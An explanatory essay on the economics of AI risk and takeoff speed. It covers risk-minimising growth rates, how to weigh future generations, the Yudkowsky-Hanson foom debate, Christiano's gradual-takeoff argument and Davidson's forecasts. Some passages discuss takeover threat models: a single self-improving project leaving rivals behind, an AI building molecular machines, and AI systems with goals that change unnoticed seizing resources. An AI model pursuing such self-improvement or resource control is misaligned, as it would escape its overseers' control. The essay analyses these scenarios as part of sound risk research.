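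The best pace then depends on which danger is larger. If existing technologies add 2% of risk over the next stage at today's pace and new experiments add 8%, halving the pace changes these to 4% and 4%, which lowers the total from 10% to 8%. If experiments add only 0.5%, doubling the pace is better because it lowers the total from 2.5% to 2%. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) is more cautious about AI. It assumes that delaying superintelligence by a year lowers the risk from AI by about 1% and adds only 0.0001% of natural risk, and it concludes that nuclear war, climate change and natural pandemics don't add enough risk to outweigh that reduction.

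Faster technological progress can also be harmful if the timing of safety measures doesn't depend on it. A treaty that takes 20 years to negotiate will still take 20 years if laboratories work faster. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety policy follows a fixed timetable and faster progress makes a catastrophe certain rather than merely possible.

In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner list three things someone would have to believe to favour faster AI development for the sake of survival. These are that AI speeds up technology in general, including the technologies that make people safer, that the danger does not rise much more than proportionally with the pace of development, and that policymakers balance consumption and safety well. Even then, the argument doesn't justify regulating the use of AI less strictly or rule out slowing down particularly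 dangerous kinds of AI.

The condition on policymakers is hard to meet when companies race each other and bear little of the danger. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, add that people have to stay in charge long enough to make the choice. A richer society can't buy more safety if AI systems with other goals already control its resources.

### Whether to count future generations

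The 15.8% of GDP in Jones's main case is based only on the value of protecting people alive today. Many people would object that this leaves out most of what extinction destroys. Jones notes that his models treat a 10% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. But humanity could recover from losing 10% of its population.

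Counting future people soon leads to extreme demands. The table extends Jones's main case, using his equations and his assumption that a future life is worth twice the remaining life of an average American today.

| Future people counted, as a multiple of today's population | Best spending on safety, as a share of GDP |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 16% |
| 1 | 30% |
| 10 | 49% |
| 100 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 83% |

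In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley object that democratic governments can't base policy on an argument that would require the present generation to sacrifice so much. They propose ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead, which they say already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes than governments do now.

Giving the future more weight doesn't always favour caution about AI, either. When Jones lowers the discount rate by about 1.5 percentage points, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7% to 3% with θ = 2. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because more people then live longer in every future generation. The 91% figure again applies only if there is no other way to get the longer lives. Someone who hardly discounts the future loses little by waiting for a safer way to get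 them.

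## What investment returns imply for the speed of takeoff

A society can stop or slow a dangerous technology only if it has time to notice the danger. With AI, that time depends on the speed of *takeoff*, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that the returns on reinvested mental work are high enough for a single project to go through takeoff on its own and leave everyone else behind. He left open whether this would take seconds or years. Hanson also expected very fast growth, but thought it would spread through the whole economy.

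### What human evolution, chess and computer chips suggest

Yudkowsky looks at what steady outside effort has achieved in the past, and asks what would happen if the improved minds did the work themselves. Suppose X years of constant effort produce a capability of X^a. Once a mind works on itself, the effort it supplies each year is proportional to its capability. The growth equation dx/dt = k·x^p then applies, with

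p = 2 − 1/a

If capability has grown in proportion to effort (a = 1), self-improvement makes growth exponential. Growth becomes hyperbolic only if capability has grown faster than effort.

His main evidence is human evolution. He sees no sign that each improvement in our ancestors' brains took ten times as long as the one before. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and use about 20% of the body's energy. If extra thinking had stopped being useful, brains would have shrunk as they became more efficient, doing the same work with less energy. Brains grew instead, so he infers that extra thinking and extra brain tissue were both still useful.

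He reads the fossil record as showing that brains improved in proportion to time or somewhat faster. This puts a at one or slightly above, so p is close to the threshold. He accepts that the "somewhat faster" may only reflect stronger selection for intelligence, in which case p could be exactly one. But he argues against the suggestion that stronger selection hid falling returns. A mutation that gives a 3% advantage has only a 6% chance of spreading through a population, and takes about 875 generations to spread through half a million individuals. If the advantage of each new mutation had become tiny, evolution would have nearly stopped. However, this argument is about the number of surviving offspring, which needn't rise in proportion to intelligence.

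Language is another difficulty. Much of the gap between people and chimpanzees may come from the ability to pass on knowledge through language, and a species can acquire that ability only once. Yudkowsky replies that humans may have barely crossed this threshold, since AI systems could copy whole skills from each other. That is possible, but the fossil record can't show how much AI systems would gain from such copying.

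The evidence from chess is mixed. Each equal gain in an unchanged program's rating requires multiplying its computing power again, but better programs brought much larger gains. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of around 2,700. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 on about a fifth of the computing power. A player with a 500-point lead scores about 95% against the weaker player. But people made these improvements, and Yudkowsky says progress sped up when they began to share their code, which moved him somewhat towards Hanson's view. The later estimate of r for computer chess by Erdil and colleagues, 0.83, is also below the level needed for self-sustaining acceleration, though its range extends above one.

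For computer chips, the simplest calculation is like Solomonoff's, but the first doubling takes 18 months instead of two years, so speed reaches infinity after three years. This calculation overstates the returns, because chip companies have spent more and more on research. Yudkowsky points out that chips still improved faster than spending grew. If research effort doubled every three years while chips doubled every 18 months, a would be 2 and p would be 1.5, and growth would still be explosive.

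He nevertheless expects chips to matter little during takeoff, because new factories take too long. An AI that earned 0.1% an hour and reinvested it all year would multiply its stake about 6,300 times, compared with 100 times for an investment that returns a hundredfold in a year. It would therefore rewrite its software and rent existing computers first. This holds only while the hourly gains last, and Yudkowsky agrees that changes to the code would eventually reach a ceiling.

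The outcome he describes also requires the AI to turn better thinking into physical power, so high returns on software are not enough. His example is an AI that works out how proteins fold and then uses them to build molecular machines. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the prediction of single proteins' shapes, but no such machines have followed. This is only modest evidence against him, because he imagined a much more capable system doing the rest of the work.

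He also predicted that a self-improving system would either get stuck without outside help or break through quickly, with only a narrow range in between. AI now writes most of the code at some AI companies, yet Chan and colleagues describe overall progress as rapid but largely steady. The prediction has not failed, since the systems still have human help, but AI has been helping with research without taking it over for longer than his prediction implies.

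### Hanson's reply

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects an argument the two began online in 2008 about "foom", their word for a sudden takeoff. Hanson imagines a company called UberTool, which develops tools that help it develop better ones. UberTool keeps its main improvements to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would convince an investor that this plan could work.

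The closest real example Hanson knows is Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to improve the tools that people use to improve computers. By 1968 his team could demonstrate video conferencing, linked documents and shared editing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never became radically productive, even at making tools. Hanson concludes that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of makers and users.

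Yudkowsky answers that Engelbart's loop was too weak. It matters how quickly a project's output becomes an input to its own work, and a better text editor didn't give Engelbart's team better brains. The distinction is fair, but it explains only why AI might differ from earlier tools. It doesn't show that one project could supply all the improvements it needs.

Hanson also says that a leader's advantage tends to be small when competitors buy from each other, share standards and can learn each other's methods. It tends to be large when quality depends on a few crucial choices or when one success makes the next more likely. He thinks leaders gained less from farming and industry than from earlier transitions because information had started to leak more easily.

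In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson argues that intelligence depends on having many tools that are not fully general, which suggests that AI improves through many small advances. Progress has been lumpier than that, since a few changes like the transformer architecture account for most of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured. But the transformer did not give Google an exclusive advantage, because its researchers published the design and rivals built on it.

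*What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (2023) quotes a later statement by Hanson that sudden advances, advances that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that stay secret for long are each rare. He puts the probability of the whole scenario at much less than 1%. That scenario also requires the AI's goals to change radically without its owners noticing, so this isn't his estimate for fast takeoff alone. Multiplying small probabilities assumes that the conditions are independent, but a company that made a sudden and broadly useful advance would have an unusually strong reason to keep it secret.

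Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagree about what counts as evidence. Hanson compares AI with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and infers that the economy might next start doubling every week to month. Yudkowsky objects that people choose different comparisons and get different answers. He also thinks a trend that human researchers produced will not continue unchanged once something else does the research. These objections are good reasons to distrust Hanson's estimate, but they don't provide an alternative estimate.

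Whether rivals can copy the leader matters more as growth accelerates, because the same head start produces a larger lead in capability. Suppose capability grows by 50% a year at first, with p = 1.5, and one project starts a month before another. After a year, the leader is 6% ahead. After 3.9 years, shortly before the equation predicts infinite capability, the leader is 3.4 times as capable. Under exponential growth of 50% a year, the lead would stay at about 4%.

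### Can one project reinvest its gains alone?

Hoffman points out in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* that self-improvement can produce a single winner only if it is both fast and the fastest way for an AI to improve. If an AI could improve faster by selling its work and buying what it needs, its progress would depend on the rest of the economy.

In his model, an AI's intelligence rises with S^α·H^β, where S is its software and H is its hardware. The AI can work on its software or earn money to buy hardware. If intelligence equals S^α·H^β, growth is hyperbolic when α + β is above one. The AI should then spend a share α/(α + β) of its effort on software, whether wages rise or hardware gets cheaper.

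A project that stopped trading would have fixed hardware, so its growth would accelerate only if α alone were above one.

| α | β | Without trade | With trade | Effort spent on own software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | Fades | Accelerates | 33% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | Fades | Accelerates | 67% |
| 1.2 | 0.4 | Accelerates | Accelerates | 75% |

Yudkowsky's scenario resembles the last row. Hanson's view fits the first two rows better, because a project that cut itself off from the economy would lose its acceleration.

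Trade doesn't rule out a single winner, however, because a company can sell its AI's work without selling the algorithms. Hoffman thinks a single winner is unlikely if companies share or license their algorithms, but if they keep them secret, the leader could gain a large advantage. The disagreement is therefore partly about technology (whether α is high enough) and partly about how well companies can keep secrets.

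We can't infer α from spending figures, because in Hoffman's model, outside money for hardware lets an AI spend more of its own effort on software even if α is low. Anthropic seems to devote a high share of its computing to self-improvement, with at least 66% going to training, research and internal work, but investors have given it money for chips that it would otherwise have had to earn.

### Why high returns might make takeoff more gradual

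The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano starts from the same high returns but reaches a different conclusion. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argues that someone will build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI first, because it is easier to build, and that this version would already transform the world.

Investment strengthens the argument for a gradual takeoff. If a future system could earn $1 trillion a year, a system a tenth as useful could earn $100 billion, and companies would spend heavily to be the first to have it. Their spending would use up the easiest gains before the $1 trillion system exists. *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism* describes the result as a continuous increase in both investment and capability.

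Christiano counts takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year. Christiano expects a slow takeoff but gives a fast one a chance of about one in three.

His "slow" takeoff can be extremely fast by ordinary standards. If world output follows the growth equation with p = 2, the first four-year doubling ends two years before the first one-year doubling starts, and output reaches infinity two years after that. Every path with p up to 3 passes his test for a slow takeoff. To fail it, output would have to jump away from a smooth curve or accelerate extraordinarily sharply.

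Investment has so far risen much as Christiano predicted. The five largest American investors in data centres plan to spend about five times as much in 2026 as they did in 2022. World output has not started to accelerate, so the more important part of his prediction is still untested.

The argument fails if investors don't foresee the returns. Actual spending on AI is a small fraction of what GATE's planner would choose, which could mean GATE is wrong or investors underestimate the coming returns. Human evolution is an extreme case of unforeseen returns, because no one invested in human intelligence in advance.

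It can also fail if the last improvements are worth much more than the earlier ones. In the weak-links formula with σ = 0.3, unlimited AI multiplies output by only 1.35 if it does half of all tasks, by 2.7 if it does 90%, and by 7 if it does 99%. AI could then improve smoothly while most of the economic effect came at the end. A slightly worse system would be worth much less, so investors would have less reason to pay for it early. The formula overstates how much of the effect comes at the end if people can quickly move to the remaining tasks.

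Secrecy is a third way for it to fail. Yudkowsky compares AI projects with hedge funds, which hide their methods, and with the physicist Leo Szilard, who delayed publishing his work on nuclear chain reactions. If a company kept its best system for its own research, outsiders would see little of what the system could earn, though the company would find it harder to hide its chip purchases.

Even if investors foresee everything, their spending has opposite effects on the speed of takeoff. It makes the approach to human-level AI more gradual, but it also builds a huge stock of chips that AI could use if it then learned to do research by itself.

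### Software, chip technology and chip production

The ways AI can improve itself require very different amounts of time and saving. Better software requires no new equipment, better chip designs require new chips, and producing more chips requires new factories and power stations.

A company can start a software explosion by moving chips from customers to research. OpenAI's move away from Astra showed that computing can be put to a new use within a week. Consumers would give up little in total. Anthropic's annualized revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 0.1% of American GDP, so even if it stopped serving customers, the national saving rate would barely change.

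Moving computing from customers to research can speed up research only by a limited amount. If Anthropic moved all the computing it used for paying customers, at most 27% of its total, to research and internal use, the computing available for those purposes would rise by about 40%. With λ = 0.8, research would become roughly a third faster. A lasting acceleration would still require returns to research above one.

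Forethought considers chip production the route most likely to sustain acceleration. But it may also be the slowest to start, because it takes much more saving and time, especially if fast expansion raises costs as steeply as it does in GATE.

A high saving rate is neither necessary nor sufficient for a fast takeoff. If software returns are high enough, a society that saves very little could have a fast takeoff using the chips it already owns. If returns diminish too quickly, a society that invests half its output will become richer, but its growth won't keep accelerating. Even with favourable returns, that society may have to wait years for factories to be built. Saving still affects the outcome because it determines how many chips exist when AI becomes able to do AI research.

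### Forecasts of how long takeoff would last

Davidson made one of the most detailed forecasts in 2023. His model measures progress by effective compute. According to *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, it predicts that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. AI would become significantly superhuman within another year.

The speed of takeoff depends on how much effective compute must grow for AI to go from doing a fifth of jobs to doing all of them. Chips and software together have recently increased effective compute about tenfold a year. At that pace, on a curve like GATE's, where each tenfold increase automates another 15% of tasks, going from 20% to 100% would take a little over five years. AI speeding up research would shorten this time, and jobs that need robots would lengthen it.

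Davidson also expected AI to help with AI research somewhat earlier than with the rest of the economy, as noted in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, which agrees with much of the model but expects less from self-improvement. The order has held up so far, since AI already does about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision, while national statistics show no clear acceleration. The three-year forecast remains untested because the three years start when AI can do 20% of all jobs, and a figure for one AI company can't show whether that has happened.

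In 2025, Davidson and Houlden estimated how much progress software alone could bring once AI does all AI research. They gave about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would. The estimates depend on how much faster research becomes at the start, on r, and on how far software is from its limits.

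A simple calculation shows how strongly r affects the speed of takeoff. Suppose AI takes over all software research and immediately makes it five times as fast as the recent pace, which tripled efficiency every year. Suppose also that the number of chips stays fixed and λ is 0.8. Since effective compute has grown about tenfold a year, a thousandfold improvement in software counts as three years of progress. Davidson and Houlden's low, central and high estimates of r are 0.4, 1.2 and 3.6.

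| r | Time for three years' progress | Time for ten years' progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 600 years | Never, in practice |
| 0.8 | 2.7 years | 90 years |
| 1.0 | 15 months | 4.2 years |
| 1.2 | 10 months | 16 months |
| 3.6 | 4 months | 4 months |

Doubling the initial speed would halve every time in the table. A ceiling on software efficiency could matter just as much. If software can become at most 10,000 times as efficient, which is GATE's default, better software can provide only four years' progress, however high r is.

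The 2026 calculations have different starting points, so they are not simple updates of the earlier forecasts. Chan and colleagues calculate a tenfold acceleration within about one and a half to two and a half years, assuming that AI does all AI research. In the model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, the six-year path to infinity also depends on feedback through chips and the wider economy. Both results leave out important delays. Ord's generation time matters most for the shortest forecasts, because ten years' progress in four months would leave time for very few large training runs, each of which would have to bring an enormous improvement.
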